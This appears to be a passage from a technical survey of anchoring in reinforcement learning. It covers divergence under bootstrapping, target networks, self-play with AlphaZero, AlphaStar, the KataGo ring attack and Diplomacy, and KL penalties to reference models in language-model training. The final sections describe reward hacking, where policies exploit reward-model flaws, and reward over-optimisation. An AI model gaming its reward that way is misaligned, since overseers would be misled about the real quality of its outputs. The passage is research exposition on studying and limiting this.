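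*Q-learning* applies this idea when the learner has to discover the consequences of its actions by trying them. It stores a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. In the average-reward version, the update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r − f(Q) + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where the maximum is over the actions available in the next state. *RVI-SAC* (2024) explains that f(Q) can be the value of one chosen state and action, or a scaled sum of all the values. What matters is that f(Q) rises in proportion when every value rises by the same amount. If all the estimates are too high, the rule then subtracts too much and brings them down.

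Fixing a reference value does not always determine a single solution. Suppose an agent can stay in either of two places for a reward of 1 per step, or move between them for a reward of −2. The average reward is 1 wherever it stays. If the first place has value 0, the second can have any value from −3 to 3 and still satisfy the equations. Yu, Wan and Sutton (2025), in *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration*, prove that the Q-learning version of relative value iteration converges to a connected set of solutions in a broad class of problems. With further conditions on the step sizes and the order of updates, it converges to a single solution, which can differ between runs.

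Choosing a reference state is like choosing sea level as the zero for measuring heights. It makes the numbers manageable but gives no information about which states are better. That information comes from the rewards, which are the anchor here. If both of the machine's payments were recorded as 0, relative value iteration would give X and Y the same value, even with the reference held fixed.

### True rewards and growing errors

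Values may not converge even when the rewards are correct. Sutton and Barto show this with two states whose values, w and 2w, depend on a single weight w. The first state always leads to the second with a reward of 0, and if all later rewards are also 0, the correct value of w is 0.

Suppose w starts at 10, the discount is 0.9 and the step size is 0.1. The second state's value is 20, so the target for the first is 0.9 × 20 = 18. The error is 8, and the update raises w to 10.8. But this also raises the second state's value to 21.6, so the next target is 19.44 and the next error is 8.64. If the learner updates only the first state, each update multiplies w by

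1 + 0.1 × (2 × 0.9 − 1) = 1.08

After 100 updates, w is about 22,000. A smaller step size slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

Updating the second state as well can correct the problem. If that state leads to the end of the episode with a reward of 0, its error is −2w. Updating the second state multiplies w by 0.6, because that state's value changes twice as fast as w. One update of each state multiplies w by 1.08 × 0.6 = 0.648, so w shrinks towards 0.

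In *off-policy* learning, a learner evaluates one policy using data from another, and it may skip the second update. If the recorded behaviour takes an action in the second state that the policy of interest would never take, the learner can't use what follows to evaluate that policy. The first state's estimated value then keeps rising towards a value that no later experience corrects.

Sutton and Barto call the combination behind this failure the "deadly triad". Its three parts are function approximation, in which states share weights; bootstrapping; and off-policy data. Removing any one of them can prevent the instability:

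- With a separate stored value for each state, the first value would settle at 0.9 times the second. It would still be wrong if the second were wrong, but it would not grow.
- Without bootstrapping, the target would be the actual total reward of 0, and w would shrink.
- With data from the policy itself, the learner would also update the second state and whatever followed it.

Each remedy has a drawback. Large problems have too many states to store a separate value for each, and a learner without bootstrapping needs more time and memory. Without off-policy learning, a system loses the ability to learn about many possible policies from a single stream of experience, which Sutton and Barto consider important for more capable agents.

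Baird's counterexample shows the same failure in a complete problem with seven states. One action leads to any of the first six states with equal probability, and the other always leads to the seventh. The policy being evaluated always chooses the second action, but the policy that produces the data chooses it one time in seven. Every reward is 0 and the discount is 0.99.

The learner has eight weights. The value of each of the first six states is twice its own weight plus the shared weight w₈, while the value of the seventh is w₇ + 2w₈. In Sutton and Barto's demonstration, w₇ starts at 10 and the other weights start at 1, so the first six states each have a value of 3 and the seventh has a value of 12. Under the policy of interest, the target for every state is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88. The first six states each have an error of +8.88, and the seventh has an error of −0.12. The six large errors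 increase w₈, which raises the seventh state's value by twice the increase in w₈ and so raises the target again.

The weights grow without limit for any positive step size, even though the learner could represent the correct values exactly by setting every weight to 0. This happens even when the learner calculates the average update for all the states instead of using random samples. But the weights converge if it updates the states as often as the policy of interest would visit them.

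Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved a general convergence result in 1997. As Baxter and colleagues summarise it, TD(λ) converges to nearly the best available weights if the value is a weighted sum of features and the learner's choice of actions does not depend on the weights. The guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks in general, or to programs that choose moves using the values they are learning. Tesauro's network met neither condition and still learned to play well, so learning can succeed without the guarantee.

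### Frozen copies in deep Q-learning

Deep Q-learning, which Mnih and colleagues introduced in its best-known form in 2015, combines all three parts of the triad. A neural network estimates the value of each action, its targets include its own estimates, and it trains on stored experience from earlier policies. To make training steadier, the method adds a *target network*, a copy of the main network that stays frozen while the main one learns:

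target = r + γ max Q_copy(s′, a′)

*Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when the same network produces both predictions and targets, each update changes both in related ways, which can lead to divergence. Using a frozen copy of the network to produce the targets keeps them fixed between replacements. The current network replaces the copy after a set number of updates, perhaps 1,000.

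In the example with w and 2w, the first state's target stays at 18 while the copy holds w at 10. The main weight moves from 10 to 10.8, then to 11.52, and eventually to 18. Refreshing the copy to 18 raises the target to 32.4. Fitting the target completely before each refresh therefore multiplies w by 1.8.

Lee (2026), in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, gives a general formula for the effect of refreshing the copy every m updates. In this example, it reduces to a factor of 1.8 − 0.8 × 0.9ᵐ per refresh:

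| Updates between refreshes | Factor at each refresh | w after 100 updates, starting from 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | about 22,000 |
| 10 | 1.52 | about 660 |
| 50 | 1.80 | about 32 |
| 100 | 1.80 | 18 |

A longer interval slows the growth considerably, but w still moves away from the correct value of 0. If the copy were never refreshed, w would stabilize at the wrong value, 18. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes periodic copying as a compromise between changing the targets at every step, which may make learning unstable, and never changing them, which prevents learning from progressing.

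Adding a real ending does not necessarily help either. In a counterexample from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, which Sutton and Barto describe, the second state leads back to itself but has a small chance of ending the episode at each step. Every reward is still 0. The learner repeatedly fits w as closely as possible to the targets for both states, then calculates new targets. If the chance of ending is 5 per cent and the discount is 0.9, each round multiplies w by 1.044.

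Giving the two states equal weight causes the problem. An episode that starts in the first state visits it once and the second about 20 times on average. Weighting the errors by those frequencies changes the factor to about 0.87, so w shrinks to 0.

The frozen copy, or target network, contains only the learner's earlier estimates. It delays the feedback between predictions and targets but adds no information about the true values. That information can enter the target only through the reward r. A target network is therefore not an anchor by itself, and neither is a reference model that the current policy periodically replaces.

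### When delayed targets help

Lee's analysis explains why frozen copies help in some problems and harm in others. It compares two extremes, refreshing the copy at every update and fitting the target completely before each refresh. Both methods have the same solutions, but one can converge when the other doesn't. Changing the second state's value or the step size in the one-weight example produces several of the possible cases:

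| Second state's value | Step size | Factor per update with no frozen copy | Factor per refresh with complete fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2w | 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.8 |
| −2w | 0.1 | 0.72 | −1.8 |
| −0.5w | 1.5 | −1.175 | −0.45 |

The weight shrinks to its correct value of 0 only when the factor lies between −1 and 1. Neither extreme works in the first row. In the second row, ordinary updates converge, but long delays between refreshes cause growing swings. Refreshing every 11 updates still works, but every 12 does not. In the third row, ordinary updates overshoot because the step size is large, and a frozen copy prevents this by keeping the target fixed while w settles.

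Lee proves that if complete fitting is stable by his worst-case test, every sufficiently long refresh interval is stable too, provided the step size is small enough for learning to settle while the target is fixed. The proof covers Q-learning with weighted sums of features, not deep networks. Intervals between the two extremes may fail even when both extremes work. Failing the test doesn't mean every run will diverge, because the test covers update sequences that a particular run may never encounter.

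Instead of replacing the copy periodically, many systems move it a small fraction of the way towards the main network after every update. Lee finds that this gradual method also converges if complete fitting is stable and the fraction is small enough. The fraction can't be zero, because the copy would keep its initial errors.

Noise is another reason to delay updating the targets. Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, tried different refresh intervals on a small grid problem and on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. With short intervals, the agent sometimes failed completely. With medium ones, it could learn quickly but then stopped improving, while with long ones it learned slowly and succeeded.

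They explain the pattern with two sources of error. Each refresh with accurately fitted targets reduces the error in the values by at least the factor γ, but fitting from random samples adds some error of its own. Early in training the values are far from correct, so even a rough fit improves them. Later the sampling error can outweigh the remaining improvement, and the learner needs more updates to average out that error.

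For Q-learning with separate stored values, Weissmann and colleagues prove that a geometrically growing refresh interval is more efficient than any constant one. Their schedule multiplies the interval by γ^(−2/3) at each refresh, so with γ = 0.9 it doubles about every ten refreshes. In their experiments, growing intervals made training noticeably steadier when the initial interval was short and did no harm when it was long. The proof does not cover deep networks. It also does not show that longer intervals would prevent the growth in the w and 2w example, because storing values separately leaves out one part of the triad.

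Recent results also suggest that the benefit of frozen copies depends on the task. Some versions of Q-learning use one network to choose the next action and another to value it. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) reports better performance in some environments when frozen copies do both jobs than when a constantly changing network chooses the action.

Some methods do without a target network. *Deep Q-Learning with Gradient Target Tracking* (2025) describes DeepMellow, which replaces the maximum in the target with a smoother function. This limits overoptimistic estimates, and DeepMellow learns faster without a target network. FR-DQN also removes the target network and adds a penalty to the training objective. *Pseudo-Quantized Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robustness to Noisy Temporal Difference Error* (2026) credits Vincent and colleagues with a less drastic option, in which the main and target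 networks share every layer except the last. This saves memory and limits how far the two can diverge.

For inferring rewards from recorded behaviour, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) argues that a target network can steady the updates but cannot change where they converge. It recommends giving up bootstrapped updates and directly minimising the mismatch between the two sides of the value equation, with a correction for bias. Without the correction, minimising the differences between successive values can produce wrong answers, as in the A-split example.

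## What game rules keep fixed in self-play, and what they leave free

In a board game, the rules decide who has won, and a program that trains by playing itself cannot change them. Its objective therefore cannot drift as a learned reward can. But the program supplies its own opponents, so the games it learns from depend on how it currently plays. The results of those games are correct, but they may give little information about opponents who play differently.

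### AlphaZero

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. For each position, its neural network produces a probability p for every move and an estimate v of the final result. To choose a move, the program explores many possible continuations, using the network to decide which ones to follow and how good they look. This search gives a revised set of move probabilities, π. At the end of the game, the rules supply the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, training minimises

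(z − v)² − π · log p

The first part pulls the estimate for every position towards the actual result, with no bootstrapping. The second part trains the network to choose moves as the search does, and the search relies on the network's estimates. A wrong estimate can therefore lead to bad moves. The error will show up in the results if the opponent punishes those moves, but the opponent is the same network and may misjudge the position in the same way.

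In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the champion chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the champion shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, two draws and eight losses. It also won 60 of 100 games of Go against an earlier DeepMind program, AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero generated its training games with its best player so far, and replaced that player only when a newer version won 55 per cent of the games between them, much as Samuel's Beta was updated only after Alpha won. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used its latest version to generate training games.

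Theory gives some reason to expect self-play to succeed. In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, suitable forms of self-play converge to a strategy that does not lose on average against any opponent. Programs for large games only approximate these methods, so the guarantee does not cover them.

### Strategies that go round in circles

Simple self-play trains each new version to beat the previous one. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that this assumes a version that beats the previous one will also beat all the earlier ones. The assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors. If the first version always plays rock, the next learns to play paper, the next scissors, and the next rock again. Each version wins every game against the previous one, but the learner has made no progress.

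*Fictitious self-play* avoids this by training against a mixture of all past versions. Suppose the learner has stored one version that plays rock and three that play paper. Scissors is the best reply because it beats three of the four. As versions that play scissors accumulate, rock becomes the best reply. The newest version keeps changing, but the stored collection approaches an equal mix of the three moves, which no opponent can beat on average.

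In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues extended this idea with AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II, a real-time war game in which players build armies and see only part of the map. They trained a *league* of agents and regularly stored frozen copies as new opponents, producing almost 900 players in 44 days. The main agents, which later played against people, played 35 per cent of their training games against one another's latest versions, 50 per cent against stored players, and the remaining 15 per cent against old players they could no longer beat and specialists trained to find their weaknesses.

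A main agent played most often against the stored players it found hardest to beat. For example, if each opponent's weight is (1 − win rate)², opponents that the agent beats 90, 50 and 10 per cent of the time account for about 1, 23 and 76 per cent of these games. With equal weights, the agent could do well on average while ignoring a rare strategy that always beat it.

Stored players cover only strategies that some agent has already found, so the league included specialists called *exploiters*. DeepMind (2019) compared them to a friend who helps a player practise by exposing the player's flaws rather than trying to beat everyone.

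AlphaStar was rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players. In a smaller experiment, plain self-play also produced a high rating, but the agent was worse at beating its own past versions. This supports training against stored past versions to reduce forgetting. Like a frozen target network, these opponents come from the learner, so they are not an anchor by themselves. Beating them is evidence of skill because the game's rules decide who won.

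AlphaStar's strength came from human data as well as from its league. Its agents began with a policy that imitated people in 971,000 recorded games, and training penalized them throughout for departing from it. The imitation policy alone ranked above 84 per cent of players, and Vinyals and colleagues found human data critical to good performance. They also note that their test, which AlphaStar played under an anonymous account, did not directly measure how easily an opponent could exploit it over repeated games.

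### Positions that self-play misses

A learner can also misjudge positions that rarely arise in its own games. Baxter and colleagues tested this with KnightCap, the chess program that had learned by playing people and other programs online. They trained another version from the same starting weights on 600 games against itself, about twice as many as the online version had played. In a 100-game match between the two, the self-taught version scored 11 per cent.

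The KnightCap paper gives two reasons why the program learned less from self-play than from stronger opponents. Chess has no dice, so a program that always plays the move it rates highest tends to repeat much the same game. Stronger opponents also forced KnightCap into positions that it misjudged and that mattered in good play. The comparison rests on one short training run, and AlphaZero later showed that self-play can work very well in chess. AlphaZero played far more games, and its games were more varied because it chose its moves partly at random and added noise to its search.

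Even such a program can have serious blind spots. KataGo, a very strong Go program, learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but learned only from its own side of the games. It learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

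The adversary won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search. It won 97.3 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, more than enough to surpass the best human players. KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games when it used ten million steps per move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer.

The adversary beats KataGo but is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. This is another cycle, since KataGo beats professionals, who would easily beat those amateurs. Wang and colleagues cite *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) as having argued that such cycles become less common as players improve. The ring attack shows that they can remain at a superhuman level. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the adversary's games and used it to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

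The game results used to train KataGo were correct, so a faulty objective did not cause the failure. The likely cause is that neither side in self-play had learned to attack a ring, so KataGo rarely lost a training game because of its misjudgment.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions with rings. The original adversary won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023. But after further training against the repaired networks, the adversary won 47 per cent of its games with a slightly different ring attack.

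Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. In one, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The defender played 18 per cent of its games against a frozen attacker and the rest against itself. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can compare distant points directly. They trained this program on its own games.

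| Program attacked | Attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, with ring positions | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with ring positions | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with ring positions | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
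| KataGo, May 2024, with more attack positions | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Final attacker from the same training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Defender after nine rounds | New ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Same new ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. Defences made attacks take more resources, and more search usually helped. But a program that had learned to beat one attacker remained vulnerable to a slightly different one. To a human player, the variations are small and hardly change how to defend.

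The vision transformer's losses suggest that the convolutional design was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining explanation, because playing only an identical opponent may discourage exploration, but they did not test this directly. They suggest training with a wider range of strategies and finding ways to produce attackers with less computing power. In their nine-round experiment, attackers used 18 times as much computing power as defenders.

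### Diplomacy and other people's conventions

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins outright by controlling 18. Players reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can support another player's unit, so cooperation is almost essential even though only one player can win. In the "no-press" version, players can communicate only through their moves.

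If nobody wins outright, a player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of all players' squares. For example, when four survivors hold 12, 10, 8 and 4 centres, the leader scores 144/324, or 44 per cent. The average score across all seven players is one seventh, about 14 per cent.

The rules fix this score as firmly as they fix the result of a chess game, but the value of a move depends on what six other players expect. Offering support is useful only if the recipient understands the offer and makes the matching move. Different groups of players can settle on different conventions, each of which works well within its group.

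Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, found evidence of this with DORA, a program that learned without human data. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the full game, a program based on human data did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, but DORA underperformed when it played with six programs based on human data. The rules and scoring were the same in both cases.

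A year later, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, added a fixed model of human play. They first trained a policy τ to imitate the moves in human games and then held it constant. Each player's policy π was then chosen to maximise

expected score − λ × KL(π, τ)

Here λ sets the size of the penalty for departing from the imitation policy. Suppose people choose move A 90 per cent of the time and move B 10 per cent, but B has an expected score of 0.25 and A has 0.20. The best policy chooses B about 15 per cent of the time when λ is 0.1, and about 94 per cent when λ is 0.01.

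When planning a turn, the resulting agents, called Diplodocus, assumed that each player's λ might be high or low. Players with a high λ would follow human habits closely, while those with a low λ would pursue the score. The agents chose their own moves with a low λ, so they could expect human-like behaviour from others without copying people's mistakes.

The researchers compared several agents in games against a mixed group of programs. They also entered four of the agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who did not know which player was the agent.

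| Agent | Use of human data | Score against programs | Score against people | Tournament rank (of 43) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty for departing from the imitation policy | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Same penalty, with a wider range of λ in training | 29% | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Learned to beat players that follow the imitation policy | 18% | 23% | 6 |
| DNVI | Started from the imitation policy, with no penalty | 15% | Did not play | – |
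| DORA | None | 13% | 13% | 32 |

Starting from human play does not have the same effect as being anchored to it. DNVI started from human play but was not anchored to it, and its predictions of human moves got worse as it trained. Diplodocus-High, which was anchored, kept predicting human moves well while its score improved.

The tournament evidence is weaker than the ranking suggests. Each agent played only 50 games, and the standard errors are 3 or 4 points. The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is convincing, but the 4-point gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot could easily be chance. A contractor also mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the results do not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players.

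### Human driving as an anchor

Driving raises a similar problem, because a car can reach its destination safely among copies of itself while behaving in ways that people do not expect. *SPACeR* (2025) addresses this by rewarding simulated cars for actions that are likely under a model of human driving, and by penalising them for diverging from that model. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses self-play to adapt driving policies to a different city.

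In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues measured how much human data such an anchor needs. Their simulated cars received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. They trained an imitation policy on a small sample of human driving, froze it, and penalised the learner for departing from it during 20 billion steps of self-play. They then placed one trained car among recorded human traffic in 10,000 new scenarios.

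| Human driving used for the anchor | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Adding half an hour of human driving data to self-play cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, though the cars left the road more often. They also drove more slowly, taking 64 steps on average to finish instead of 38. A program that learned by imitation from 52 days of human driving had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6 per cent, so the improvement came from combining human data with self-play.

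The recorded traffic could not react to the trained car, and the experiment ran entirely in simulation. In the 200 hardest scenarios, the at-fault rate rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 per cent. The trained policies drove much better than the imitation policies that anchored them, but Cornelisse and colleagues could not fully explain how self-play corrected the anchors' mistakes.

### Matching the anchor to the failure

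The rules alone kept each game's objective from drifting. Training against stored opponents helped AlphaStar avoid cycling through strategies and forgetting how to beat earlier ones. KnightCap's online opponents exposed positions it misjudged. In Diplomacy and driving, a fixed model of human behaviour kept the learner's conventions compatible with people's.

These remedies are not interchangeable. DORA could not have learned which conventions people use by playing more games against copies of itself. And a model of human play might not have protected KataGo. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the ring weakness before their adversary found it.

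## Penalties for moving away from a fixed reference model

In Diplomacy, a frozen model of human play kept the agents' moves intelligible to people. Developers of language models use a fixed reference model in the same way. Two papers from 2019 show the problem this method addresses and the form it took.

### Agents that stopped writing English

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) used two translation programs. The first translated French into English, and the second translated that English into German. Both had learned from human translations. The researchers then trained the pair together, rewarding the first program when its output helped the second produce the right German. The reward did not depend on whether that output was still English.

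They scored both languages with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation:

| Further training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Second program only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both programs, task reward alone | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both, plus a reward for fluent English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Both, plus rewards for fluency and for matching a picture | 23.7 | 27.9 |

The German improved while the English got worse, an effect known as *language drift*. The fluency reward came from a fixed language model, trained on Wikipedia, that scored how probable each message was as English. This reward restored much of the English, but a fluent message can still have the wrong meaning. Lee and colleagues give the example of a program that means "2 elephants and 1 lion" but could still get a high fluency score for a sentence about democracy. The extra reward for matching a picture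 of the scene recovered some of the meaning. Both constraints also improved the German, so keeping the language human did not reduce performance in this task.

### The penalty in early preference training

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, against a reward model fitted to people's choices. Following earlier work by Jaques and colleagues, they subtracted a penalty from the reward r for each answer y:

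R(y) = r(y) − β log [π(y) / ρ(y)]

Here π(y) is the policy's probability of giving answer y, ρ(y) is the reference model's, and β scales the penalty. If training has doubled an answer's probability, the logarithm is 0.69, and with β at 0.5 the answer loses 0.35 points. Averaged over the policy's answers, the penalty equals β times the KL divergence.

Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty to keep the policy's answers varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model was reliable. In tasks where people judged only the style of a passage, it also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. In some runs they set a target for the divergence instead of fixing β. The program then raised β by up to 2 per cent at each step when the policy was too far from the reference, and lowered it when the policy was too close.

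After training on only 5,000 human comparisons, the model wrote cheerful continuations that people preferred to the original model's 88 per cent of the time. The summarization results were harder to interpret. After 60,000 comparisons, the model copied whole sentences 71 per cent of the time from Reddit posts and 98 per cent of the time from news articles. People preferred these summaries to human-written ones by wide margins, perhaps because the labellers used copying as a quick test of accuracy. The copied summaries were more accurate, with 26 of 30 Reddit summaries making only supported statements, compared with 6 of 30 before training. But the penalty, which applied throughout training, did not stop the model from learning to copy.

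### The best policy under the penalty

As with the Diplomacy agents, the aim is to find the policy π that maximises

J(π) = expected reward − β × KL(π, ρ)

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this objective to work on optimal control by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007. It has an exact solution. Define a new distribution

π\*(y) = ρ(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of ρ(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

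r(y) = β log [π\*(y) / ρ(y)] + β log Z

Substituting this for the reward in J makes the terms in ρ cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π, π\*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π\*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, states that the objective "tilts the reference policy toward high-reward responses". *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets the formula as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

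Suppose the reference model gives a sound answer with probability 0.9 and an answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model with probability 0.1. The reward model scores the exploit 2 points higher. The formula multiplies the odds of the exploit by exp(2/β):

| β | Exploit's share | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 0 |
| 4 | 15.5% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 45% | 0.41 |
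| 0.5 | 86% | 1.58 |

Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A value of β therefore means little without the scale of the rewards.

How often the reference model produces the exploit matters just as much. If it had done so once in 1,000 answers instead of once in ten, the exploit's share at β = 0.5 would be 5 per cent. An exploit that the reference model could never produce would stay at zero for any β.

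The same arithmetic applies if the common answer is instead a popular misconception, the rare one is true, and the reward model correctly prefers the truth by 2 points. At β = 4, the true answer reaches only 15.5 per cent. If the reward model had no preference, the misconception would stay at 90 per cent. The penalty therefore anchors the policy to the reference model's behaviour, and to the truth only as far as the reference model was already accurate.

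*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) similarly argues that when a policy is trained with a faulty checker, the penalty limits how much the policy changes but not in what direction. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge because it limits the damage from a bad reward without repairing the reward.

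### A reference that moves

Some systems replace the reference model with the current policy from time to time. In the example, a first round at β = 1 produces a policy proportional to ρ(y) × exp(r(y)). If that policy becomes the reference for a second round, the result is proportional to

ρ(y) × exp(r(y)) × exp(r(y)) = ρ(y) × exp(r(y)/0.5)

After two rounds, the policy is exactly the solution for one round at β = 0.5. The exploit's share rises from 10 to 45 per cent in the first round and to 86 per cent in the second, and a third round would take it to 98 per cent. The divergence measured in each round looks modest, at 0.41 in the first and 0.36 in the second, but after the second round the policy is 1.58 from the original model. Replacing the reference weakens the anchor, and with enough rounds the original model has no influence on any choice where the rewards differ.

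Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive the general rule that i rounds at β match one round at β/i. In their experiments, however, resetting the reference model worked better than any fixed value of β they tried. A small model trained to summarise Reddit posts beat the reference summaries 62 per cent of the time with a fixed reference model and 78 per cent with resets.

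The formula describes the best possible policy, but a real training run stops before reaching it, and resets change the path it takes. Ackermann and colleagues think that long training between resets moves the policy to regions where small changes to it barely affect the reward, and they found the reward model more accurate there. But a fixed reference did slightly or clearly better than resets with one of the four models they tested on summaries and two of the three they tested on a broader set of instructions.

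*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes an older method that also reduced drift without a permanent reference. The method repeatedly copies a dialogue agent, trains the copy on the task, and has the original agent imitate the copy's messages. In a translation game, this preserved more of the human language and improved task performance.

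### Measurements of over-optimisation

The example assumes the exploit is known in advance. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI measured what happens when nobody knows where the reward model is wrong. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

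The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and fell. This is *reward over-optimisation*. The gold score followed simple curves in d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d (a − b log d)
- Best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest: gold score = d (a − bd)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at a gold score of 1 when d is 2 and returns to 0 when d is 4. Gao and colleagues fitted that curve on samples of up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed its prediction for 60,000. Larger proxies and more labels gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked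 at almost the same divergence.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the gold score at any given divergence stayed the same. The penalty made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much as stopping training sooner would. They warned that this finding might depend on the training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, so overoptimization occurs even without a separate reward model.

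Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, showed why the gold score falls. As their policy moved away from the reference, the proxy's accuracy on the policy's own answers dropped towards 50 per cent, no better than guessing. With β at 0.01, ordinary training raised a small summariser's win rate against human-written summaries from 16 to 21 per cent.

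Ono and colleagues' remedy gives less weight to an answer if a small change in the reward model would change whether it is rated above or below average. With the same penalty, this raised the win rate to 60 per cent. But when they cut the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.001, the gold score collapsed with or without the remedy. In this setting, the penalty was necessary but not enough on its own.

### Large errors at a small divergence

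Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty may fail to deter extreme behaviour. Their result concerns *heavy-tailed* errors, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than at any exponential rate. When rewards have such a tail, the sum Z in the solution is infinite for every β, and no best policy exists.

For example, suppose the chance that a reference answer scores above t is 1/t², and that the high scores are errors. A policy can raise that chance to 10/t. Such answers then add at least 10 points to the average reward, whatever t is, but the divergence shrinks as t grows:

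| t | Reference's chance of scoring above t | Policy's chance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 |

In the second row, the policy behaves like the reference model 99,999 times out of 100,000, so its answers are no more useful than before, but its average reward is 10 points higher. If the reference model's chance of scoring above t were e^−t instead, raising the average reward by 10 points this way would require a divergence of about 10 for any large t.

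Kwa and colleagues also proved that the true quality of answers grows without limit as β approaches zero if quality has no upper limit, and if errors and quality are independent and both have light tails. They doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice.

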